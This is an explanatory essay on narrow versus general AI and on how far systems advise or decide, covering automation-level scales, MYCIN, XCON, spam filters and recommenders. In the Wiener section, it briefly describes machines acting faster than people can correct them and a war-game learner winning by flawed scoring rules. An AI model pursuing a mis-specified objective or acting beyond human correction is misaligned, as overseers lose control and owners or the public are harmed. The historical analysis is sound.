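# Narrow and general AI, and the shift from recommending to deciding

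## What a system can do and what it may decide

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people ordinarily do by thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or judging whether a borrower will repay. These systems differ in how many kinds of task they can handle, and in whether they produce advice that a person may reject or decisions that take effect without a person's approval. A spam filter does only one job, but it has long filtered email without anyone approving each decision. This casts doubt on the common account that AI used to be both narrow and advisory and is now becoming both general and autonomous.

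Narrow AI means a system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. Goertzel (2007), an AI researcher, took the term from one of Ray Kurzweil's books and applied it to systems that are "highly intelligent in some narrow domain". His examples were Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, and the Stanford car that had won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles. A narrow system can therefore be very capable at its task. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2024) rates a system's performance, meaning how well it does a task, separately from its generality, meaning the breadth of tasks it can do competently. It classifies AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, as a narrow system with "virtuoso" performance.

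Artificial general intelligence (AGI), at the broad end, is a system that can do most of the cognitive tasks people can do. Researchers and companies define it differently. Goertzel admitted that his own version was fuzzy, and placed it somewhere between Deep Blue and a theoretical machine that could solve anything if it had more computing power than the universe contains. Much of today's software falls short of AGI on most definitions but is clearly not narrow. A general-purpose model can perform many distinct tasks, such as summarising a contract and finding the fault in a program, without anyone rebuilding it for each one.

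### Advice, decisions and actions

A recommendation has no effect until a person acts on it. An automated decision settles a matter without a person first judging the case. An action changes something outside the system, such as a bank balance, and can follow a decision immediately or wait for someone to carry it out. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) contrasts a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. The two programs might use the same forecasts but have different authority to act on them.

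Autonomy is the extent to which a system may choose and carry out actions without human approval. It depends on permission as well as ability, and an owner can grant or withdraw permission overnight without changing the model. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools, such as a browser or a payment service. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of "agent", and they treat autonomy as one of five dimensions on which a system can be more or less of an agent.

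Four familiar kinds of software show how breadth and autonomy combine. One of them, the recommender system, ranks items for a user by predicted interest.

| System | Breadth | What becomes of the output | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommender | Narrow | Advice: a ranked list of titles | No film plays |
| Spam filter | Narrow | Decision: the message goes to the junk folder | The message stays out of sight |
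| Chatbot | Broad | Advice: text that the user may use or ignore | Nothing changes outside the conversation |
| Shopping agent | Broad | Action: it places an order and pays | The goods arrive |

The film recommender is harder to classify than the table suggests. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) puts automated recommendations among the systems that do only the analysis and leave the final selection to a person. The viewer does choose which film to watch, but the ranking largely determines which films appear on the screen, since nobody reviews the thousands of titles it pushes out of view. A film service that starts the top title automatically has turned its recommendation into an action, even though the ranking is the same.

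Kasirzadeh and Gabriel go further and put numbers on four real systems, using separate scales from 0 to 5 for autonomy and for generality.

| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot of 2022 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a language model of 2024 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 2 |

The car ranks above both language models on autonomy and below them on generality, so the two cannot be a single scale. The language models tie on generality but differ on autonomy, largely because one of them had tools such as control of a browser. These scores are the two authors' judgements, not measurements, and some are debatable. For instance, AlphaGo's 3 for autonomy describes moves inside a game that people start and stop. Four hand-picked systems can show that generality and autonomy don't guarantee each other, but not how often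 they occur together in practice.

### Ten levels of automation

Engineers had a scale for dividing work between people and machines long before there were chatbots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people operate underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot to do an unfamiliar job on the seabed alone, so an operator at the surface and a computer had to split the work between them. Sheridan and Verplank distinguished ten ways of splitting it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, revised the list, and later researchers mostly cite their version. In paraphrase it runs:

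1. The computer gives no help. The person decides and acts.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries out its suggestion.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
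9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The 1978 version of the scale started slightly higher. At its lowest level, according to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the person did everything until the computer took over to carry out the decision.

The steps between levels vary in size. Up to level 5 the computer only recommends, and nothing happens until the person says yes. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects. At levels 7 to 10 it decides and acts on its own. These four levels differ in what the person finds out afterwards, and so in whether anyone can reverse a mistake.

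The film recommender belongs at about level 3 and a chatbot that offers a single answer at level 4. A spam filter is close to level 8, because the user can find out what it did by opening the junk folder. The shopping agent could be at level 5 if it asks before it pays, or at level 7 if it pays and then sends a receipt, and its settings usually determine which it does.

The scale is still in use. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied it to software that helps people explore data. The review found examples of only five of the ten levels, and systems that select and execute actions by themselves were less common. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* reports a criticism by Dekker and Woods that such lists make design look like a conjuring trick, as though an engineer could pick a level and let the machine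 take over the person's share of the work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens would have agreed in part. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and can give the operator new work in coordinating with the machine. At level 6, for example, the operator has to watch for decisions to stop, a task that does not exist at level 1.

A single number also cannot describe a system that does some parts of a job alone and leaves other parts to people. Their main revision therefore split the job into four stages, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the decision.

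Their own example was the ground proximity warning in an aircraft cockpit. The device detects that the aircraft is flying towards the ground and plays the words "pull up!", but the pilot has to do it. Because the device offers one suggestion, it is at level 4 for selecting a decision. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes a more uneven case, REsCUE, which picks out unusual cues in the behaviour of a person receiving executive coaching. It works at level 10 for gathering and analysing information and at level 1 for the other two stages, because the coach alone interprets the cue and chooses what to ask next. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) describes the reverse imbalance, in which a program can carry out an action the user chose by itself, at level 10, and then only suggest, at level 4, what the results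 might mean.

The ten descriptions fit the first two stages loosely, since they were written about decisions and collecting data involves little that a person could veto. Separating the four stages still prevents the common mistake of calling a system autonomous because it does a lot of work before a person makes the choice.

### One loan application, handled four ways

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan of £9,000. Software gathers her income, debts and repayment record, and analyses them to estimate a 14 per cent chance that she will default. What happens next depends on how the bank uses that estimate.

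The bank might only show the score to a loan officer. He reads the 14 per cent and the applicant's explanation of a payment she missed two years ago, then makes up his own mind. This is level 1 for selecting the decision, however sophisticated the calculation behind the score.

The screen might also display a suggested answer, "refuse". That puts the software at level 4, or at level 5 if one click of approval also sends the letter. The officer's check is a form of human review, in which a person checks a machine's output before or after it takes effect. The suggestion is still a recommendation, but it brings a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. The explanation of the missed payment is still in the file, but the officer may give it less weight, or not read it, with "refuse" at the top of the page.

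In a third arrangement, level 6, the system sends the refusal at five o'clock unless the officer stops it. This level is the hardest to classify. If the officer opens her file, thinks about it and lets the refusal stand, a person has judged the case. If he has sixty files that afternoon and never reaches hers, the bank has made an automated decision about her. The written procedure and the screen are the same in both cases, so classifying the decision requires knowing what he did that day.

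Finally, the software may refuse her within seconds. This is level 7 if the officer gets a notice and level 8 if he has to look the case up. If she appeals, a person might still review her file, but the decision would already be in force.

The software is equally narrow in all four arrangements and gives the applicant the same 14 per cent. The bank has changed only how much the software may decide. It could also let the software approve low scores and refuse high ones while officers handle the middle, and then no single level would describe the system. Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes the operator's role, here the loan officer's, and leaves out the applicant. If every refusal letter has the same wording, she cannot tell from hers whether the system is at level 1 or level 10.

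### Autonomy inside definitions of AGI

People conflate breadth and autonomy partly because some definitions of AGI include both. Goertzel wanted an intelligence that could enter an unfamiliar context and work out how to achieve its goals there "autonomously and proactively". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Anyone who starts from either definition will naturally assume that progress towards AGI means progress towards machines that act unsupervised.

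Other definitions leave autonomy out. Google (2025) described AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". OpenAI's page *Our vision for the future of AGI* also referred to systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A system that answered questions in nearly every field better than most people can, but did nothing else, would have a strong claim to be AGI under Google's wording and a weak one under the charter's.

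"Autonomous" also means different things in these discussions. Goertzel meant able to learn and cope without a teacher. His illustrations were a machine that works out the rules of a game from examples, and one that can learn the language and customs of a new country, as a person does after moving there. The bank's software has no such ability, but it is autonomous in the sense that it is allowed to refuse people without anyone's approval.

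There is still a reasonable case for keeping autonomy in the definition. Much paid work consists of noticing what needs doing and then doing it, and a system that needs a person to set up every step has not taken over the job. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, takes no side on whether AGI must be autonomous and asks only that a definition make its position clear, because otherwise nobody can tell whether performance on request counts. The paper gives OpenAI's charter only a middling mark on this test, because replacing a worker implies some position on autonomy that the definition does not spell out. The definition does include the words "highly autonomous", but the test concerns whether a system sets its own goals, which the charter leaves open. A highly autonomous system might choose its own projects, or it might work unattended on projects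 that people assign. The scores are one author's, and no independent assessor has yet tried to reproduce them.

Morris and colleagues avoid the problem by using only performance and generality to define their levels of AGI. They treat autonomy as a choice for the people who deploy a system.

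## 1950s to 1980s: general ambitions and expert systems that advised

Researchers in the 1950s expected computers to become broad and to take charge at about the same time. In the review *Weizenbaum book*, Lederberg (1976), a geneticist who worked with AI researchers at Stanford, recalled forecasts that machines would soon translate Russian into good English and beat chess masters, and might then take over much of industrial management and military command. He called them "simply wrong". By the time he wrote, the AI programs that impressed specialists were narrow, and most of them gave advice.

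### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the best-known general program, the General Problem Solver (GPS). *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes it. GPS was general because its method did not depend on the subject. A person described a starting position, a goal and the permitted moves, and the same program looked for a route from the start to the goal. *An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving*, a textbook chapter, presents GPS as a model of how people solve problems in any field, as Newell, Shaw and Simon intended.

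The method is means-ends analysis. The program compares the current position with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for a move that reduces that kind of difference. If the move isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a smaller goal of its own. *General Problem Solver*, a reference page, reproduces the program's working on a logic puzzle, which was to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R" using a fixed set of rewriting rules:

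1. R is on the wrong side. One rule lets the two halves of an "and" change places, which gives "(if not P then Q) and R".
2. The right half now matches. The left half still has an "if" where the goal has an "or".
3. The program tries a rule that produces the right sort of change, but the rule applies only to expressions that already contain an "or". Getting one is no easier than the problem in step 2, so the program abandons this line.
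4. Another rule rewrites "if not P then Q" as "P or Q", which gives "(P or Q) and R".
5. Only the order inside the brackets is wrong. The swapping rule fixes it, the two expressions are identical, and the program stops.

By 1969 Newell and George Ernst had tried GPS on eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi and the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. All were small problems, and the search grows quickly as solutions get longer. If ten moves are possible at every step, a five-step solution is one of 100,000 sequences and a ten-step solution is one of ten billion. Means-ends analysis narrows the search only if someone has told the program which moves reduce which differences, and a person had to work that out for each subject. Some problems also need a step that seems to lead away from the goal, such as rowing people back to the bank they started from.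 Outside puzzles, there is often no complete list of moves to supply, and even the starting position may be uncertain. A doctor choosing an antibiotic, for example, may not know what the patient has.

### Feigenbaum's case for knowledge

From 1965 Edward Feigenbaum, who had been Simon's student, worked at Stanford with Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan on DENDRAL, a much narrower program that inferred a molecule's structure from the fragments it left in a mass spectrometer. The program got better mainly as chemists added facts about how particular molecules break apart. In 1977 Feigenbaum stated the general conclusion that a program's problem-solving power comes chiefly from specialist knowledge of its subject, and only secondarily from the generality of its reasoning method. People now call this the knowledge principle.

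This gave researchers a reason to stop looking for one method that solved everything and start interviewing experts. They built expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to cases in one field, usually as a large set of if-then rules. Feigenbaum's evidence came from a handful of programs in subjects where experts could already state much of what they knew. Lederberg made a similar point, agreeing that the successes in chemistry and mathematics depended on "strong theories" of the subject. So the principle described well what worked on the computers of the 1970s, but it was a weaker argument that general methods could never catch up.

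### MYCIN, the consultant

Buchanan also helped to build MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections. It covered bacteria in the blood at first and later meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a session from June 1978. The session opened with a message that the program was "designed to advise you" about therapy, and the doctor then typed answers to a series of questions. MYCIN's designers gave it no power to prescribe, so it could only suggest a treatment. That puts it at about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale for the treatment decision.

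One of its rules, in paraphrase, ran:

> If the organism is gram-negative (it does not keep the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules whose "then" part named one, and tried to establish the "if" parts. If a fact was missing, it looked for another rule that could supply it, and asked the doctor if there was none. This was similar to the way GPS used subgoals, but MYCIN had hundreds of medical rules to work with.

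The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (definitely false) and +1 (definitely true) that expresses how strongly a specialist thought the evidence supported the conclusion. If the evidence was uncertain, the program scaled the number down. For example, if the organism's shape had a certainty of 0.8, the rule above would contribute 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

Now suppose the findings are certain, and a second rule, from different evidence, supports *Bacteroides* with 0.4. Adding the two would give 1.0, which is far too confident. MYCIN instead let the second rule close 40 per cent of the gap that the first had left:

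0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76

Taking the rules in the other order gives the same total, and a third rule at 0.5 would raise it to 0.88. However many such rules agree, the total never reaches 1. The formula assumes that each rule brings separate evidence. If two rules reflect the same finding, the program counts it twice and the total is too high.

### How good the advice was

MYCIN's developers had already tested its advice on blood infections, with encouraging results. But the specialists who judged the advice knew it came from a computer, and they disagreed with one another about the right treatment. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore mixed the program's recommendations with those of human prescribers and did not tell the judges which were MYCIN's.

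A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult past cases of meningitis from a county hospital, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case. Five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student read a summary of each case and wrote a prescription. They could use any textbook and take as long as they liked. MYCIN worked from the same summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all ten prescriptions for each case, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that one prescriber was a program.

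| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most evaluators approved, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
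| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, well above the five specialists' average of 55.5 per cent. But it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, which is too little to rank one above the other. The significance test that Yu and colleagues report supports only the weaker claim that the evaluators did not rate all ten prescribers alike, and the student's low score alone would partly explain that result.

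The evaluators disagreed about which prescriptions were acceptable, so MYCIN's score of 65 per cent does not mean that it was wrong a third of the time. In one case it prescribed penicillin alone, as did four of the eight evaluators. The other four wanted a second drug as well and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. MYCIN had no failures on the cruder test of whether the drugs would have worked against the organism that doctors eventually identified. The hospital's own doctors had none either, but they had prescribed widely to be safe. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

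Ten cases is a small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledged, and they chose hard cases on purpose. A person had already examined each patient and written up the findings, and no patient was treated on MYCIN's advice. Even with more cases, the study would have measured the quality of MYCIN's recommendations but not what would happen to patients once doctors started receiving them.

### Why it stayed a consultant

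MYCIN never entered routine care. Yu and colleagues wrote that they had not settled whether practising doctors would accept the program, how it would affect patient care, what it would cost or what its legal implications would be. There were also practical obstacles. The program ran on a large shared research computer, and a consultation could take half an hour of typing because the program had no connection to the hospital's records.

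MYCIN's narrowness was another reason to keep a doctor in charge. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", later described what happened when someone entered a case of cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration long before the course ended. McCarthy added that a doctor would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well. MYCIN's advice could be excellent on average, but it was safe only if the person using it had the medical knowledge the program lacked.

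### XCON and the factory floor

Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, gave a similar program a much larger role. A customer's order for one of its VAX machines could include dozens of parts, and salespeople often left out a cable or listed components that did not fit together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote XCON, first called R1, to correct these errors, and Digital began using it in 1980. The program added missing parts to each order and produced diagrams showing where every part went in the cabinets. Technicians assembled the machine from these diagrams.

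XCON also ran on if-then rules, but it worked forwards. A typical rule might be that if the current step is to fit a power supply, and this cabinet needs one and has room, the program puts it there. Each placement set up the next, and the program seldom had to undo one. By the mid-1980s it had processed about 80,000 orders, with a reported accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent. A commonly repeated estimate puts the saving to Digital at $25 million a year. XCON needed constant upkeep because every new product required new rules, and the set grew from several hundred to several thousand.

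XCON was no more general than MYCIN, and configuring computers is, if anything, a narrower subject than infections. Digital could let XCON settle routine configurations because mistakes were cheap to fix and easy to notice. A technician holding a part that did not fit knew at once that something was wrong, and Digital, which had chosen to rely on the program, paid for the correction. A mistake in treating meningitis harms the patient, and by the time anyone notices, it may be too late to change the drugs. In this comparison at least, how much a program could decide depended more on the stakes and the chance of catching an error than on the program's breadth.

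### Machines too fast to correct

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had already asked what happens when people can't catch the error in time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the belief that a machine can only do what its makers put into it and so must stay under their control. His counterexample was a draughts (checkers) program that adjusted its strategy based on past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who had programmed it.

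Wiener granted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A machine can finish a task long before anyone works out how it is doing it, and by then criticism is useless. He compared this to a driver who sees the wall only after hitting it. An off switch does not solve the problem by itself, because the person also has to know when to use it. He compared someone without that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because no information comes back about where the limbs are.

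He also saw that a machine could do exactly what it was instructed to do and still ruin its owner. In his example, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises output, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The danger is worse in war, because a machine that learns to fight from war games will learn to win by the rules of the game. If those rules leave something out, it could win by the game's scoring even though the country is lost.

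None of these machines is general, and the danger comes from letting them run. The bottle factory is a slightly odd illustration of speed, since six months is plenty of time to count bottles and a limit on stock would have prevented the problem. It better illustrates an owner watching the wrong number. But the draughts example does support Wiener's main claim. It also shows a weakness in the timed veto at level 6 of the later scale, which is of little use if understanding the case takes longer than the time allowed.

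### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT objected to delegating some tasks to machines, however well the machines performed. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and he was disturbed that users confided in it. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is calculation, which a programmer can in principle write down, while choosing depends on judgement, which Weizenbaum thought came from having lived a human life. Comparing a 14 per cent risk with the bank's cut-off is deciding in his sense, whereas settling how many defaults the bank should accept so that poorer people can borrow is choosing.

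McCarthy wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book, and the two men continued the argument by email in April 1976. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied having said that computers could not reason as powerfully as people. He saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer might reach, but he thought it would remain alien to some human affairs because a computer would learn about the world differently from a person. He argued that even if a machine psychotherapist "cured" patients, it would encourage them to see themselves as objects, and he compared this to lobotomy, which "cured" certain disorders but did terrible harm.

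McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, answered that a different upbringing does not rule out understanding. People who grow up deaf and blind arrive at a view of the world much like everyone else's, despite their very unusual experience. He argued that if lobotomy destroys essential parts of a personality, it isn't a cure, so the example shows only that one should measure results properly. When an institution makes bad decisions by computer because it fed the program wrong assumptions, he blamed the assumptions and not the use of logic. McCarthy supported no existing computer therapist and thought the research premature, but he did not consider the work immoral in itself, provided it underwent the tests for benefit and side effects that medicine normally requires.

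McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed less than their tone suggests. Both thought a computer should not do what no person should do, and the harm Weizenbaum feared to patients' image of themselves looks very much like a side effect that a McCarthy-style trial could test for. The remaining question is whether handing a choice to a machine can be wrong when every measurable result is good. Weizenbaum thought so, but he offered this as a belief about what human culture could bear, and in 1976 neither man had a working system to test it on. His distinction between choice and calculation is also hard to apply, because someone has to choose the bank's cut-off, and the software then carries out that choice by calculation each time it refuses an applicant.

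Not everyone who built such systems dismissed the book. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) thought that even readers who were not alarmed could use the book to sharpen their moral criteria. Lederberg found much of it obscurantist, but he too wanted people to keep responsibility for moral decisions. He advised treating each complex program as an experiment and trusting it only as far as experience justified, however clever its designers.

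### A rule attributed to IBM

The most quoted statement from this period is that a computer can never be held accountable and therefore "must never make a management decision". It comes from a typed page, supposedly from an IBM training course of 1979. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image of the page to a Twitter post of February 2017. According to the account he collected, someone had found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times and could not find it. The page could still be genuine, since IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. But its date and source depend on one person's word, and nobody can show that the line was ever IBM policy.

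The page's argument is also incomplete, because the manager who let a computer make a decision can still be held accountable for it, even though the computer cannot. The argument supports a ban only if delegating the decision lets the manager escape blame.

### Searle's strong and weak AI

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI", which readers often confuse with narrow and general AI. Weak AI was the view that computers are a useful tool for studying the mind, and strong AI was the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind and understands things. Searle argued against strong AI by imagining himself in a room, following English instructions for handling Chinese symbols. His written replies might convince a Chinese speaker outside, but he would not understand a word of Chinese, and he thought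 a computer running a program was in the same position.

Searle was writing about minds, whereas the contrast between general and narrow AI, which got its present names much later, concerns tasks. If Searle was right, a program could do every cognitive job a person can and still understand nothing. It would be AGI by Google's definition, which is based on capability, but strong AI would still be false. MYCIN's scores would be the same whether or not anything in the program understood what meningitis is. Searle's terms also do not determine how autonomous a system is, since that depends partly on what its owner permits.

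## 1990s to 2016: narrow AI inside consumer products

MYCIN and XCON depended on specialists who could state their knowledge as rules. From the 1990s, companies increasingly used machine learning, in which a program derives its own procedure from past examples. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, gives the example of a company that wants to catch fraudulent logins. The company collects old login attempts, labels each one fraudulent or legitimate in hindsight, and uses software to find a rule that predicts the labels.

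Machine learning put AI into products that millions of people used, mostly without thinking of them as AI. Spam filters and shopping recommenders were among the earliest, and both are simple enough to work through by hand.

### The arithmetic of a spam filter

By the late 1990s, several email programs let users write their own rules to filter junk mail. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues argued that this was a poor solution because most people can't write reliable rules and junk mail keeps changing. They instead gave a program messages that people had already sorted into junk and legitimate mail, and it calculated which features separated the two.

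Their method, the naive Bayes classifier, treats each feature of a message as a piece of evidence and multiplies the pieces together. Suppose the program learns from 1,000 junk messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, so that the odds on a new message start at 1 to 1. It counts how often each feature occurs in each pile. With invented numbers, the counts might be:

| Feature | Junk messages with it | Legitimate messages with it | Effect on the odds of junk |
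|---|---|---|---|
| "free" | 300 | 30 | × 10 |
| "money" | 200 | 10 | × 20 |
| "!!!!" | 80 | 10 | × 8 |
| "meeting" | 5 | 100 | ÷ 20 |

A message containing "free" and "money" has odds of 10 × 20 = 200 to 1 in favour of junk, a probability of 99.5 per cent. A row of exclamation marks raises the odds to 1,600 to 1, or 99.94 per cent. If the message also mentions a meeting, the odds fall to 80 to 1, or 98.8 per cent.

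Sahami and colleagues' filter classed a message as junk only if its estimated probability of being junk was above 99.9 per cent, so it would catch only the second of these three versions. The threshold turns an estimate into a decision, and it is high because losing a real message is much worse than seeing an unwanted one. If losing a real message is L times as bad, the filter does the least harm by classing a message as junk only when that probability is above L ÷ (L + 1). A threshold of 99.9 per cent therefore suits someone who would put up with 999 junk messages to avoid losing one real message.

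In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) used a much lower threshold of 90 per cent, which implies a ratio of 9. That is close to his estimate that for most users losing a legitimate message is "an order of magnitude worse" than receiving spam, although he also counted words from legitimate mail twice as a further precaution.

The method is "naive" because it treats the features within each pile as independent. Junk mail often contains "free" and "money" together, so the filter partly counts the same clue twice and becomes overconfident, as MYCIN did when two rules reflected one finding. Sahami and colleagues did not believe their probabilities were very accurate, but they kept the 99.9 per cent threshold because it looked reasonable next to the values the filter produced. Graham found that few messages scored near the middle, so moving his threshold would have made little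 difference.

Sahami and colleagues tested the filter on 251 messages that had arrived after the ones it learned from. Judging by the percentages they reported, the filter wrongly marked 5 of 76 legitimate messages as junk and missed 10 of 175 junk messages when it used words alone. They then added about 35 suspicious phrases, such as "be over 21", and about 20 other clues, including whether the message came from a university address and whether it arrived at night. The improved filter marked no legitimate messages as junk and missed only 3 junk ones. This result is encouraging, but 76 legitimate messages is a small sample. A filter that wrongly junked one legitimate message in 50 would still make no mistakes on 76 of them about a fifth of the time.

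Most of the 20 extra clues came from one short brainstorming meeting, so the filter still relied on human knowledge, although far less than MYCIN did. Graham's filter learned more of its clues from examples. He trained it on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and it identified "ff0000", the code for bright red, as one of the best signs of spam. The name of the programming language Lisp appeared often in his legitimate mail and never in his spam, so messages containing it were likely to get through. He reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and junked nothing legitimate. These results come from one person's mail, but Graham wanted every user to have a personal filter anyway, partly so that people could decide for themselves what counted as spam.

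A user can overrule the filter by opening the junk folder. Graham saw that this safeguard weakens as the filter improves, because people stop checking a folder that almost never contains anything they want. A very accurate filter makes fewer mistakes, but each one can therefore do more damage.

### How Amazon ranked its products

Amazon had about half a second to pick a few products for each visitor out of several million. The usual method was to find customers with similar tastes and recommend what they had bought, but comparing one shopper with 29 million others took too long. Amazon compared products with each other instead, as Linden, Smith and York described in *Amazon.com Recommendations* (2003).

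Two products count as similar if the same people tend to buy both. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two products' lists of buyers. If each purchase counts as 1, it simplifies to:

similarity = customers who bought both ÷ √(buyers of the first × buyers of the second)

Suppose 100 of a shop's customers have bought a certain tent and 400 have bought a certain rain jacket. The shop also sells a stove, a lantern and a bestselling novel.

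| Product | Buyers | Also bought the tent | Similarity to the tent | Also bought the jacket | Similarity to the jacket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | 64 | 40 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Lantern | 25 | 20 | 0.40 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Novel | 10,000 | 60 | 0.06 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

More of the tent's buyers own the novel than own the stove. But so many other people have bought the novel that this is weak evidence of what campers in particular want, so the formula gives it a low score. A customer who has bought only the tent sees the stove first, then the lantern, then the novel. If she has also bought the jacket, the program combines the scores from both purchases. One simple way is to add them, which moves the lantern to the top.

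Amazon built its table of product similarities in advance, because this was the slow part of the work. With N products and M customers, the number of steps was proportional to N² × M in the worst case, but in practice it was closer to N × M because most customers had bought very little. When a visitor arrived, the program only had to look up the products she already owned, so the size of the catalogue hardly affected how long this took. Linden and colleagues said the program could make good recommendations from as few as two or three purchases.

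They also reported that shoppers clicked and bought far more often in response to recommendations than to banner advertisements or bestseller lists. They published no figures, and the comparison favors recommendations because banners weren't tailored to the viewer. In a 2017 account quoted by the IEEE Computer Society, Smith and Linden wrote that the original algorithm had spread to most of the web and helped people find videos and news.

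The program has no information about what a tent is for. It needs only a record of who bought what, so the same method could rank films or newspaper articles. Each recommender was still narrow, because somebody had to supply new data and apply the method to one particular choice.

### Whether ranking is only advice

A product ranking is arguably advice, because the customer still decides what to buy. Amazon's customers could also filter their recommendations, rate products, see why the shop had recommended something, or ignore the list and search.

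A recommender arguably does some of the deciding, because most people choose from what is in front of them. In 2015 two Netflix executives, Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, wrote that recommendations influenced about 80 per cent of the hours people streamed, and that searches accounted for the rest. They added that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of browsing, having looked at perhaps 10 to 20 titles. In January 2018 YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said that recommendations drove more than 70 per cent of the time people spent watching there.

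Both figures are old and come from the companies themselves. They measure how much viewing starts from a recommendation, not how much the ranking changed what people watched. The recommender selects nearly everything on Netflix's home screen, so the 80 per cent largely shows that people choose from the home screen. Someone who had already planned to watch a series and found it in the top row would still count as influenced by the recommender.

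*The Power of Rankings*, a 2018 paper by the economist Raluca Ursu, used data from the travel site Expedia to separate the effect of a hotel's position from the effect of its quality. Expedia had shown some visitors its hotels in random order, and those near the top still got more clicks. But once people had clicked on several hotels, position made no further difference to which one they booked. The order strongly affected which hotels travellers considered, but they chose among those themselves.

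A service can influence viewing without ranking anything, by changing what happens when the viewer does nothing. Researchers at the University of Chicago studied 76 American Netflix users and found that switching off autoplay, which starts the next episode automatically, reduced how long they watched each day and in each session. The study was small and tested only one feature.

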